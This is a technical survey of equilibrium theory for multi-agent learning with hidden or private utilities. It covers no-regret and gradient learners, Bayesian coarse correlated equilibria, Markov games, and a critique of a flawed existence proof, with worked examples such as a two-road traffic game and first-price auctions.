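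The method works well as a way to save messages. On a set of competition mathematics problems with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, ECON scored 81.5 per cent using about 1,630 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, while three rounds of debate scored 71.6 per cent using about 2,155. On a travel-planning benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo, 9.3 per cent of ECON's plans met every requirement, compared with 3.7 per cent for debate. Letting the agents see each other's answers as well raised performance by only 1.1 per cent but raised token use by 42.4 per cent.

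The evidence that ECON reaches an equilibrium is weaker. The paper attributes an average improvement of 14 per cent to reaching one, but accuracy can improve for many other reasons, and the paper does not report how much an agent could gain by deviating in the main experiments. The paper also suggests that groups of different models do worse because it is harder for them to reach equilibrium. In one comparison, however, three different small models scored 74.2 per cent on the mathematics problems, against 67.7 per cent for three copies of the same small model.

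## The view that agents need no beliefs about others' utilities

Some researchers hold that agents can learn from their own payoffs, without a prior or beliefs about anyone else. For example, a vehicle that uses the same two roads every day could ignore the other vehicle's preferences, keep track of its payoff from each road, and take the better one more often. Game theorists call such learning uncoupled, because an agent's updates do not depend on the other agents' utility functions. No uncoupled rule of the usual kind can guarantee a Nash equilibrium in every game, so these researchers aim for a looser equilibrium that agents do reach.

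### Regret

Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by always taking the best single action. Suppose a vehicle with a weight of 0.7 on speed makes ten trips, and the other vehicle takes the fast road on four of them. The first vehicle takes the fast road five times, finds it empty twice, and earns 2 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.9. It would have earned 3.0 by always taking the safe road and 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 by always taking the fast road. Its regret is 4.2 − 2.9 = 1.3, or 0.13 per trip.

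A learning rule has no regret if its average regret per round falls to zero (or below) over time, whatever the other agents do. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that such a rule must randomise. An opponent could predict the choices of a deterministic rule and arrange for the chosen action to yield 0 and every other action to yield 1. The agent would then receive nothing, while some fixed action would have yielded at least half the maximum.

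The best-known rule, exponential weights, chooses action a with a probability proportional to

(1 + ε)^(Uₐ/h),

where Uₐ is the total that action a would have earned so far, h is the largest possible payoff in a round and ε is the learning rate. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles whenever it pays off. With k actions, n rounds and a well-chosen ε, the expected regret per round is at most

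2h√(ln k / n).

For two roads and payoffs of at most 1, this comes to 0.17 after 100 trips and 0.017 after 10,000. The most common version of SODA also uses exponential probabilities of this kind.

Exponential weights requires the payoffs that the agent's other actions would have given, but other no-regret rules require only the payoff the agent received. An agent with a private utility runs the rule separately for each of its types, so that the no-regret property holds for each type.

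### Two looser equilibria

The shared signal in a correlated equilibrium works like a mediator who privately recommends an action to each agent, much as traffic lights signal some drivers to go and others to stop. Game theorists have extended this idea to hidden types in several non-equivalent ways. The version here comes from *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026).

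Let σ be a joint distribution over all agents' types and actions that agrees with the prior on the types. An agent's recommendation must tell it nothing about the others' types beyond what its own type does. Then σ is a Bayesian correlated equilibrium (BCE) if

E[ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; θᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ; θᵢ) | θᵢ, aᵢ ] ≥ 0

for every agent i, type θᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative a′ᵢ. Here uᵢ is the agent's payoff from the actions taken. No agent gains by disobeying after it has seen its recommendation.

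A Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium (BCCE) must satisfy the same inequality, but with the expectation conditional on θᵢ alone. An agent knows its type but has to decide whether to switch to a fixed action before it sees the recommendation.

Every BNE is a BCE. In a BNE the agents randomise independently once they know their types, so an agent learns nothing more from its own action about what the others will do. Each action that a type uses is a best reply for that type, which is the BCE condition. Every BCE is also a BCCE, because averaging the BCE inequalities over an agent's recommendations gives the BCCE inequality.

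If each agent has only two actions, the two looser conditions are equivalent. Switching to a fixed action changes what an agent does only when the recommendation was the other action, so the agent gains nothing by waiting to see the recommendation before deciding whether to switch.

In the two-road game, these conditions leave only the BNE. As before, a vehicle with w below 1/2 never takes the fast road. The other vehicle therefore occupies the fast road at most half the time, which makes that road the better choice for any w above 2/3. Each vehicle then takes the fast road at least a third of the time, so vehicles with w below 3/5 avoid it. The next bounds are 5/8 and 8/13, the same sequence as the repeated best replies, and they converge to 0.618. If the weights lie on a fine grid, only those next to 0.618 remain undetermined. In this game, vehicles that track only their own payoffs will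 end up at the equilibrium threshold, provided their play converges to a BCCE.

### From no regret to equilibrium

Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, proved that no-regret learning converges to Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium. Their model follows Selten's reading, in which every type is a separate player. In each round, every type of every agent chooses an action. One type is then drawn at random for each agent, and only the drawn types play their actions and receive payoffs. The proof assumes finitely many, independent types.

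The no-regret property concerns the opponents that a type met, whereas the equilibrium condition averages over the prior, so the proof has to connect the two. All types choose their actions before chance selects the players, so the selection cannot depend on those choices. Across the many rounds in which the agents had the same plans, the types are therefore fresh draws from the prior, and their frequencies converge to it. With probability one, every limit of the record of play is a BCCE. Agents never need to know the prior, even though it determines which opponents they meet.

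Hartline and colleagues also prove that play is reasonably efficient in many games. They measure welfare as the sum of the players' utilities and the auctioneer's revenue. Their condition is called smoothness. For any valuations v, there must be a deviation a*ᵢ for each player such that, whatever actions a the players are currently taking,

Σᵢ Uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ; vᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT(v) − μ·R(a).

OPT(v) is the highest possible welfare and R(a) is the current revenue. A first-price auction of a single item satisfies this with λ = 1/2 and μ = 1. In the deviation that shows this, the bidder with the highest valuation v bids v/2 and the others bid nothing. If v/2 wins, that bidder earns v/2. If it loses, someone is already bidding at least v/2, so the right-hand side is zero or negative.

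In equilibrium no player gains by deviating, so the players' utilities add up to at least OPT/2 − R, where OPT is the maximum welfare and R is the revenue. Welfare is the sum of utilities and revenue, so it is at least half the maximum. Using a randomised deviation in the argument raises this bound to 1 − 1/e of the maximum, about 63 per cent. In general, a (λ, μ)-smooth mechanism guarantees at least λ/max(1, μ) of the maximum welfare.

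| Mechanism | λ | μ | Guaranteed share of the highest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction of several identical items | 0.63 | 1 | 63% |
| All-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Greedy combinatorial auction, bundles of up to two complementary items | 0.63 | 2 | 32% |
| Bandwidth shared in proportion to bids | 0.25 | 1 | 25% |

When valuations are hidden, a bidder cannot calculate a deviation that depends on everyone's valuations. In the proof, the bidder instead draws imaginary valuations for its rivals from the prior and deviates as if they were real. This sampling is only a step in the proof, and the learners never have to do it.

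The guarantee on speed is very weak. The bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of possible joint strategies, and a strategy specifies an action for every type. Two bidders, each with ten possible valuations and ten possible bids, have 10²⁰ joint strategies. Under the bound, getting within 0.1 of the welfare guarantee with 95 per cent confidence could take more than 10³⁰ rounds, although actual learners may be much faster.

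### Correlation without a signal

The theorem describes the record of play, in which actions may be correlated because the agents all adapt to the same history. This is a problem for decentralised execution, where agents have no common signal. Suppose two vehicles each put a fixed weight of 0.8 on speed and have learned to take turns on the fast road. Each earns 0.5 per trip on average. Either vehicle would have earned 0.4 by always taking the fast road and 0.2 by always taking the safe road, so neither has any regret.

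Suppose the designer stops the training and has each vehicle follow its average behaviour, taking the fast road at random half the time. The vehicles no longer take turns, and each earns 0.3. Either could earn 0.4 by always taking the fast road, so these policies are not an equilibrium. A no-regret guarantee is therefore most useful for agents that keep learning after deployment, or for games in which every BCCE is close to a BNE.

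### How loose the coarse equilibrium can be

Two bidders who each value an item at 1, and know this about each other, both bid 1 in the Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction and earn nothing. But there is also a coarse correlated equilibrium in which they collude. Suppose they always submit the same bid, and this bid is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e. They bid 0 about 37 per cent of the time, and 0.26 on average. Each wins half the time and earns 0.37. A bidder who switched to a fixed bid of x would win whenever the common bid was lower, and would earn

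(1 − x) × 1/(e(1 − x)) = 1/e ≈ 0.37,

so neither bidder has any regret. The welfare guarantee offers the seller no protection, because the item always goes to someone who values it at 1. Welfare is at its maximum, while the seller gets about a quarter of the Nash price.

This outcome would not hold if a bidder could see its recommended bid before bidding. The bidder could add a cent, win every time and nearly double its earnings. In *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, Fujii (2023) similarly objects that coarse equilibria in general are usually unnatural because they assume players will follow recommendations even when they would do better to disobey.

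Fujii's alternative is the communication equilibrium, in which a mediator first asks the players for their types and then recommends actions. No player can gain by lying about its type, disobeying, or both. Players can reach such an equilibrium by minimising what Fujii calls untruthful swap regret. For example, a bidder with a valuation of 0.8 asks how it would have done if it had bid as it does at 0.6, and if it had also replaced every resulting bid of 0.3 with 0.35. The two colluding bidders would have large untruthful swap regret. Fujii gives an efficient algorithm whose regret is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and shows that most of the known welfare guarantees carry over. The result is still a correlated equilibrium, so the problem of executing it without a common signal remains.

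With hidden valuations, whether bidders can collude without regret depends on the prior. In *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Ahunbay and Bichler (2024) calculated how far a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium (BCCE) can be from the Bayesian Nash equilibrium when two bidders choose from a grid of up to 21 bids. In all-pay auctions, this distance shrank in proportion to the grid spacing under every prior they tried. In first-price auctions, it shrank reliably only if higher valuations were no more common than lower ones. They also proved that a continuous first-price auction has a unique BCCE if higher valuations are strictly less common than lower ones, but only among symmetric, smooth strategies in which bids never fall as the valuation rises. A normal distribution does not meet this condition on the prior.

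The reason is that collusion pays better when high valuations are common. Suppose a rival's valuation is below v with probability v², so that the equilibrium bid is 2v/3. A bidder who won for certain at that price would earn v/3. If both bidders instead bid zero and split the wins, each would earn v/2. With uniform valuations, the equilibrium bid is v/2, so both options earn v/2. Ahunbay and Bichler give examples in which bidders with high valuations coordinate on low bids and have no regret. They conclude that the no-regret property alone cannot rule out collusion between bidding algorithms in first-price auctions for display advertisements.

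### Why gradient learners do better

Yet gradient learners such as NPGA ended up close to the BNE in experiments, including some with normally distributed valuations. In October 2026, Bürgermeister and colleagues offered an explanation. They study projected gradient ascent, in which each type of each bidder has a table of probabilities for its bids. At each step, the bidder shifts the table in the direction that increases its expected payoff fastest, then adjusts it so the probabilities are valid again.

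Gradient learners satisfy more conditions than the no-regret property requires. Let h be any smooth, bounded function of the bidders' probabilities, and suppose that moving in the direction that increases h would, on average over time, have increased the bidders' payoffs. Gradient steps move in the direction that increases payoffs, so they would have kept increasing h. Because h is bounded, this cannot continue forever, so in the long run moving in any such direction yields no average gain.

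Bürgermeister and colleagues apply this argument to quadratic functions, which keeps the calculations manageable. A deviation then moves probability from bid a to bid a′ at the rate

d(a′, a) = Q(a′, a) + q(a′),

where the matrix Q is symmetric. The rates must keep total probability constant and cannot be negative for a′ ≠ a. Switching to a fixed bid is one such deviation. So is exchanging two bids, for example bidding 0.3 whenever one would have bid 0.2 and the reverse. With three or more bids, replacing 0.2 with 0.3 while leaving every other bid alone is not on the list, though a BCE has to withstand it. A distribution that withstands every deviation on the list is a Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibrium (BSCCE), and the sets are nested:

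BNE ⊆ BCE ⊆ BSCCE ⊆ BCCE.

Exchanging bids breaks the collusion described above. If bids are in cents, one bidder can exchange 0 and 0.01. It then wins outright in the 37 per cent of auctions where the common bid is 0, and loses in the fewer than 1 per cent where the common bid is 0.01. It gains about 0.18 per auction. When valuations are known, other collusive patterns survive such exchanges, and the BSCCE set remains much larger than the BCE set.

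Bürgermeister and colleagues proved that in any Bayesian game with finitely many types and actions, every limit of the average play of projected gradient ascent is a BSCCE. For two-bidder first-price auctions, they also calculated the BSCCE farthest from the BNE on increasingly fine grids. With the prior v², where the BCCE set stays large, the squared distance was roughly 1/(10ξ) for a grid with ξ steps. At 20 steps, this gives a squared distance of 0.005 and a typical difference of 0.07 between the bids, not much more than the grid spacing of 0.05. The BSCCE set shrank more slowly when very high valuations dominated or when bidders had little uncertainty about each other's valuations.

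The theorem concerns average play, but here a small average distance from the BNE means that play was close to it in most rounds. The BNE assigns a single bid to each valuation, and a round's distance from it is never negative, so rounds on opposite sides cannot cancel out.

Several parts of the explanation remain unproved. There is only numerical evidence that the BSCCE set shrinks when the BCCE set does not, and it comes from coarse grids because the calculation already took 11 minutes at 30 steps. The theorem assumes that bidders know their exact expected payoff gradients, while real learners estimate them from samples. It also does not directly cover NPGA, which trains neural networks instead of tables. The calculations did not include bidders with different priors, and nobody knows whether the BSCCE set is similarly small in games other than auctions.

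### Markov potential games

In a game with many states, an action affects both the current payoff and later states, so an agent can no longer calculate its regret by replaying the record with a different action. The results below also concern ordinary equilibria rather than Bayesian ones. Each agent's reward function is hidden from the others but does not change between episodes.

The strongest results are for Markov potential games. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's utility. Agents that each improve their own utility in this way are therefore all increasing the same function. A team with a common reward is the simplest case.

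Private weights can violate this condition. In the two-road example, sharing the fast road lowers vehicle 1's utility by w₁ and vehicle 2's by w₂, and a potential exists only if these are equal. Dividing each vehicle's utility by its own w makes the losses equal without changing its best replies, but there may be no such rescaling when agents affect each other on several objectives.

Several independent learning methods provably converge to Nash equilibria in Markov potential games where every agent sees the state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this result to agents that see only their own noisy observations, actions and rewards. Each agent's policy depends on its last m observations and the actions between them.

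1. Each agent plays many episodes with its current policy, occasionally taking a random action.
2. From its own record, it estimates which window follows each window and action, and the average reward.
3. It works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of each action after each window.
4. It shifts its policy slightly towards the best action, and the process repeats.

The shifts are small because agents that all switched at once could go round in circles.

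The proof assumes that each agent has its own local state, which the other agents' actions do not affect, so agents influence each other only through rewards. Those rewards must have a potential at every step. Old observations must lose relevance at a rate of at least ρ per step, and the policies must visit the windows that matter for a best reply often enough. Every observation must also be possible in every local state, so an agent's local state cannot include its weight vector, which it knows for certain. The theorem therefore doesn't cover weights that are redrawn for each episode.

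Under these assumptions, with high probability, at least one of the policies the agents try is an approximate Nash equilibrium, even against deviations that use the full history. The theorem doesn't identify which one. Using a window of m steps instead of the full history changes an agent's value by at most 4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1) in a game with H steps. With H = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this bound is 0.78 for a window of 10 steps and 0.0008 for a window of 20, though no window needs to be longer than the game.

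The amount of data required is quasi-polynomial, meaning that its exponent grows only logarithmically, and it does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. The theorem still requires more than 10⁴⁸ episodes per update with two actions, a window of 10, a target error of 0.1 and observations that can be as rare as one in ten. The algorithm converged in simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative navigation task, so the bound probably greatly overstates the data needed.

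### General games with many states

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, do not require the game to have a potential. Their agents see the state but not each other's policies, payoffs or value estimates, and they share no random signal. In the easier version, each agent learns after every episode exactly how well each of its actions would have done in each state. In the harder version, each agent sees only its own trajectory and estimates these values from it. This requires every state to occur with at least some minimum probability as long as all agents explore.

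The algorithm uses different learning rates for different steps of the game. Policies for early steps change slowly and those for later steps change faster, so later decisions face a fairly stable mix of situations. The record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would have gained much by switching to any other policy, including one that uses the full history. In the easier version, the error after T episodes of H steps is of the order

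T^(−3/(3H+1)).

Agents need about 22 times as many episodes to cut the error to a tenth of its size if H = 1, but about 215,000 times as many if H = 5.

Discounting limits the number of episodes needed for long games, because rewards far in the future hardly count. For any fixed discount factor, the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in the target accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a target error of 0.1, agents can ignore everything after step 51, but the bound for 51 steps is still more than 10⁶⁶ episodes.

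Yorulmaz and colleagues also argue that no polynomial-time method can achieve high accuracy, even with a central computer. Their argument assumes that a certain search problem about circuits takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published subexponential algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT. OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). These algorithms rule out the exact assumption, because one can write the search problem as a 3-SAT formula of proportional size. However, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that their small advantage disappears for problems of size n whose formulas need about n log n variables. The algorithms therefore don't rule out a slightly weaker assumption, which ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent.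 The hardness result for Nash equilibria that the argument uses needs only this weaker assumption.

In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) conclude that standard algorithms reach a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. Here, a mediator draws a policy for every agent, and each agent sees the current state but not the policies. No agent can gain by replacing its current action with a fixed one if the drawn policies determine all later actions. "Bayes" refers to what agents can infer about those policies from the state, not to private types.

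In any finite discounted game, a version of REINFORCE approaches this set when each agent sees only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. The average regret falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so cutting it to a tenth takes at most about 1,000 times as many episodes. The exponent does not worsen as games get longer, whereas it does in the result of Yorulmaz and colleagues.

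The faster rate applies to a weaker equilibrium, in which an agent might still gain by changing its actions in several states at once. The set of these equilibria can also be large. In an example where two players decide whether to invest in a shared resource, the stationary Nash equilibria allow only three pairs of investment probabilities in the state where the decision matters, while the new concept allows a region of pairs, including one in which each player invests a third of the time. D'Andrea and Light obtain a stronger guarantee for games such as traffic routing, where each of many agents has little influence on the next state. In these games, the averaged policies come close to a coarse correlated equilibrium in which agents also can't gain by changing their whole policy, and the error shrinks as the number of agents grows.

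## Whether an equilibrium exists when utilities are hidden

Li and colleagues argue that no equilibrium exists when agents know only the distribution of each other's weights, and they use this result to argue for seeing or modelling utilities. Their proof contains an error, and standard theorems guarantee an equilibrium in the case it rules out. An equilibrium can still fail to exist for other reasons, one of which matters for agents with several objectives.

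### Three theorems

In all three theorems, an agent's type consists of an observation and a weight vector. The theorems differ in what agent i knows about the weights of another agent j.

| Theorem | What agent i knows about agent j's weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only that they come from a uniform distribution over all weight vectors | The BNE concept is "inapplicable" |
| 2 | Their actual values, which agent i observes before it acts | A BNE exists |
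| 3 | That they are a continuous function of agent j's private observation | A BNE exists |

The appendix that contains the proofs numbers these theorems 4 to 6. Theorems 2 and 3 also assume that rewards change continuously with the actions and that each agent's set of actions is compact. (A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Finite sets are always compact.)

Only Theorem 1 could support the claim that agents need access to everyone's weights or a structured model of them. Theorems 2 and 3 give sufficient conditions for an equilibrium, so one might still exist when agents have less information. The conference paper nevertheless cites Theorem 2 as the reason agents need all the weights.

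### Where the first proof goes wrong

The proof considers an agent i of type θᵢ that takes action aᵢ while the others follow their policies π₋ᵢ. If wᵢ is the agent's weight vector and fᵢ its reward vector, its expected utility is

E[ wᵢ · fᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)) | θᵢ ].

Li and colleagues then reason as follows.

1. Agent i has no information about the others' weights, so its belief about them is the uniform distribution, whatever its own type.
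2. The others' actions depend on their own types, so these actions are not measurable with respect to agent i's type.
3. Therefore the reward is not measurable either, and its expectation does not exist.
4. Without expected utilities there are no best replies, so the definition of a BNE has nothing to apply to.

We can average a function only if it is measurable. Roughly speaking, a function is measurable with respect to some information if that information determines its value. Step 2 is correct in this sense, since agent i cannot work out from its own type what the others will do. But step 3 doesn't follow. The expectation averages over the others' types, so the others' policies only have to be measurable with respect to those types. Li and colleagues assume this when they define a policy.

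Similarly, a gambler betting on a die can't predict how it will land, but can still calculate the expected payout by averaging over the six faces.

The proof of Theorem 2 relies on the kind of average that step 3 rules out. In that theorem, the agents see each other's weights but not each other's observations, and Li and colleagues calculate an agent's expected utility by averaging over the observations it cannot see. If step 3 were valid, it would rule out this calculation and every other game in which players act on private information.

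A more charitable reading is that agent i knows how the weights are distributed but cannot predict the others' actions because it does not know their policies. This makes it difficult for the agent to find its own policy, but it does not affect whether an equilibrium exists. The equilibrium condition compares each agent's policy with its alternatives while holding the others' actual policies fixed, whether or not anyone knows them.

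### Two checks

The two-road game meets the conditions of Theorem 1, since the vehicles' weights are independent and uniform and neither vehicle receives a signal about the other's weight. Yet it has an equilibrium, in which both vehicles use a threshold of 0.618. For a vehicle with a weight of 0.7 on speed, the expectation that is said not to exist is the integral of 0.7 from 0 to 0.618, or about 0.43.

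Theorem 3 also contradicts Theorem 1. Suppose each agent's observation is a random weight vector, independent of the others' and uniform over all weight vectors, and the agent adopts it as its weights. The function from observations to weights is then the identity, which is continuous, so a BNE exists by Theorem 3. But although agent i knows this function, it can deduce only that agent j's weights are uniform, so the BNE concept is inapplicable by Theorem 1.

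A designer can always append an agent's random weights to its observation in this way, so Li and colleagues' distinction between random weights and weights that depend on observations does not affect whether an equilibrium exists.

### Finitely many types

The oldest existence theorem, which dates to Harsanyi's 1967 work, covers games with finitely many players, actions, types and possible payoffs (Hellman and Levy, 2017, *Bayesian games with a continuum of states*). Each player then has finitely many rules for choosing an action given its type, so the game in which a lottery draws the types is an ordinary finite game. Nash had already proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise.

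This theorem does not restrict the prior, so the types may be correlated in any way. The agents may even hold different priors, because in Selten's reading each type is a separate player, and a player's expected payoff can be calculated from its own beliefs.

This theorem covers many simulated tasks. A computer stores weights to a limited number of digits, so only finitely many weight vectors exist. If the observations and actions are also finite and episodes have a maximum length, the task is a finite game. Its equilibrium may require an agent to choose at random between complete policies at the start of an episode. Garrido-Merchán notes that an agent with perfect memory of its own observations and actions can achieve the same by randomising at each step. A network that receives only the latest observation may be unable to do this, and then there may be no equilibrium among the policies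 it can represent.

### Continuous types

If weights can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many types and Harsanyi's argument no longer works. The standard theorem for this case comes from Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*. Its main conditions, as Einy and Haimanko (2019) describe them in *Equilibrium Existence in Games With a Concave Bayesian Potential*, are these:

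- Each player's set of actions is compact.
- For any given types, the payoffs change continuously with the actions. This always holds if there are finitely many actions.
- The joint distribution of types is absolutely continuous with respect to the product of the players' separate distributions. In other words, any set of type combinations that would have probability zero under independent draws also has probability zero under the actual prior.

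The last condition holds if the types are independent or have a joint density, so independent, uniform weights satisfy it. Under the assumptions about actions and rewards that Li and colleagues make in their other two theorems, an existence theorem from forty years earlier already covered the case they call inapplicable.

Milgrom and Weber represent a strategy as a joint distribution over a player's types and actions. The tables that SODA learns for auctions are discretised versions of this distribution. Balder (1988), in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, strengthened their existence theorem and proved it for behavioural strategies, which give each type its own probability distribution over actions. A type-conditioned policy is a behavioural strategy.

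The condition on the joint distribution is needed because highly correlated types allow hidden coordination. Suppose the two vehicles always have the same weight w, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Every possible pair of weights lies on the line w₁ = w₂, which has probability zero under independent draws, so the condition fails. Let vehicle 1 take the fast road when the nth binary digit of w is 1, and let vehicle 2 take it when that digit is 0. The vehicles never meet on the fast road for any n. But as n grows, each policy switches between the roads so rapidly that it approaches a coin toss at every weight, and two vehicles that toss coins meet on the fast road a quarter of the time. The expected payoffs therefore jump in the limit, but the usual existence proof requires them to be continuous. With independent weights there is no jump, because the vehicles meet there a quarter of the time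 for every n.

A game that fails this condition can still have an equilibrium. In the example, each vehicle can infer the other's weight from its own, so the equilibria for visible weights are also equilibria when the weights are hidden.

With continuous private weights, agents often don't need to randomise. Einy and Haimanko cite a 1982 result by Radner and Rosenthal for games with finitely many actions and independent types, where no single type has positive probability. In such games, if each player's payoff depends on its own type but not directly on the others' types, there is an equilibrium in which each player's type determines a single action. Independent weight vectors from a continuous distribution fit this description, and the threshold rule on the two roads is an equilibrium of this kind.

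Auctions violate the continuity condition, because a bidder's payoff jumps when the winner changes. Later theorems allow some kinds of jump. For the simplest auctions, one can verify the equilibrium directly from the bidding formula.

### Private information without an equilibrium

Some games with highly correlated types have no equilibrium. Simon (2003) gave the first known example, a three-player game, in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria*. In *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, Hellman (2012) gave an example with two players and two actions each that does not even have an ε-equilibrium for ε below 0.01.

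In Hellman's game, the state consists of a whole number and an infinite sequence of coin tosses. Each player can narrow the state down to at most three possibilities. A player's best action depends on what the other player would do in a neighbouring state, which depends on what the first player would do in the next state along, and so on without end. Only a policy that varies too irregularly to be measurable can satisfy all these conditions.

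Measurability matters in Hellman's game, which has an equilibrium in non-measurable policies, but such policies have no well-defined expected payoff. Unlike in the proof by Li and colleagues, the problem is that a policy is not measurable with respect to its own player's type. Trained agents cannot have this problem, because neural networks compute measurable functions.

These examples mean that Theorem 3 probably needs an extra condition. Hellman points out that the players in Simon's game know their own payoffs, as agents with private utilities do. Li and colleagues put no limit on how the agents' observations may be correlated, so Theorem 3 appears to cover games like Simon's. In Hellman's own game, neither player knows its payoffs, and Hellman left open whether a game can lack approximate equilibria when players do know them.

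These failures are unlikely to trouble designers. Hellman and Levy regard such games as rare and hard to construct except by conscious effort. Independent sensor noise will usually give the agents' observations a joint density, and then Milgrom and Weber's condition holds. Some classes of games also have equilibria no matter how the types are correlated. Einy and Haimanko list two-player zero-sum games with continuous payoffs as one such class, and they prove the same result for games with a continuous, concave potential and convex, compact action sets. In the latter, any policies that maximise the expected potential form an equilibrium.

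### What remains of the claim

Li and colleagues are right that agents need beliefs about one another, because an agent without them has no expected utility. In Garrido-Merchán's market-entry game, the incumbent gives way because 60 per cent of potential entrants are strong. If fewer than a third were strong and both types still entered, the incumbent would do better to fight. An incumbent with no belief about the proportion could not work out which reply was best.

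An agent needs some model of the others' behaviour to calculate a best reply, although a single probability is enough in the two-road case.

The agents in Theorem 1 already have a prior, and the theorem is supposed to show that a prior isn't enough. This conflicts with counting a prior as a "structured model" of the others' utilities, although that reading would make the conclusion of Li and colleagues correct.

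### Nonlinear utilities of average rewards

The theorems about private types assume that agents maximise an expected payoff. An agent with a nonlinear utility function might instead apply that function to its average rewards, as the commuter with a monthly travel budget does. An equilibrium may then not exist, even if every agent knows every utility function.

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*. In one of their examples, two agents each choose left or right and always receive the same reward vector as each other.

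| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: left | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1: right | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

Write (x, y) for the average reward vector. Agent 1's utility is x² + y², so it wants the two objectives to be as unequal as possible. Agent 2's utility is xy, so it wants them to be equal. If agent 1 goes left with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, then

x = 2(p + q) and y = 4 − x.

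Substituting for y gives the two utilities in terms of x alone:

agent 1: 8 + 2(x − 2)²

agent 2: 4 − (x − 2)².

Whatever agent 1 does, agent 2 can make x equal to 2 by choosing q = 1 − p. In an equilibrium, x would therefore have to be 2, and agent 1's utility would be 8. But agent 1 could then always go in the direction that agent 2 takes more often (or either direction, if agent 2 takes both equally often). This would move x at least 1 away from 2 and raise agent 1's utility to at least 10. So no pair of policies is an equilibrium.

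There is no close approximation to an equilibrium either. For any pair of policies, let d = (x − 2)². Agent 2 could gain d by deviating, and agent 1 could gain at least 2 − 2d. If d is below 2/3, agent 1's gain is above 2/3. So whatever policies training produces, at least one agent could gain 2/3 or more by deviating.

Nash's theorem doesn't apply because randomising lowers agent 1's payoff. With ordinary expected payoffs, any random mixture of best replies is also a best reply. Here, if agent 2 goes left half the time, agent 1 gets 10 from always going left or always going right, but only 8 from tossing a coin.

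This problem does not arise if the agents apply their utility functions to each outcome before averaging. Agent 1 then gets 16 when the agents choose the same direction and 8 when they don't, while agent 2 gets 0 and 4. This is an ordinary finite game, and it has an equilibrium in which both agents toss a coin, with expected utilities of 12 and 2. Rădulescu and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium. Utilities defined by weight vectors also avoid the problem, because a weighted sum gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging.

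A mediator who recommends actions does not reliably solve the problem. Rădulescu and colleagues show that if the recommendations change from round to round and the agents care about their average rewards over all rounds, there may be no correlated equilibrium. If each agent instead receives one recommendation that never changes, they find that choosing among the four joint actions with equal probability gives a correlated equilibrium. But their definition covers only deviations to another single action. If agent 2 is told to go left, it expects rewards of (3, 1), which are worth 3 to it. If it tossed a coin to choose its action, it would expect (2, 2), worth 4, so it has a reason to disobey.

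### Utilities that favour balance

Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) show in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* that a finite game has an equilibrium if every agent's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two reward vectors is never worth less than the worse of the two. Agent 2's function xy is quasiconcave when rewards are not negative. Agent 1's function is not, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 16 while their average, (2, 2), is worth only 8.

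The proof treats every randomised policy as a single action in a new game with infinitely many actions. Quasiconcavity ensures that a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, a property that agent 1's best replies lack. Economists often assume quasiconcave utilities because these describe someone who prefers a balance to an extreme. A robot's utility may not be quasiconcave if the robot gains nothing from a second objective until that objective passes some minimum.

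Ropke and colleagues also construct a game that has no equilibrium and gives both agents the same utility function, x² + y². Whatever the other agent does, an agent's two actions give different average reward vectors, so with this function neither agent would ever randomise. One agent does better by matching the other's action, while the other does better by choosing differently, so no pair of fixed actions is stable. Hidden utilities cannot explain the lack of an equilibrium, because each agent could learn the other's utility function by looking at its own.

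Similar results hold for tasks with many steps. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) covers agents that apply their utility functions to the reward at each step. The task is then an ordinary game with a single reward per agent, and an equilibrium exists. According to the paper, policies in equilibrium for one utility function may not be in equilibrium for another, so an agent with changing weights needs a type-conditioned policy.

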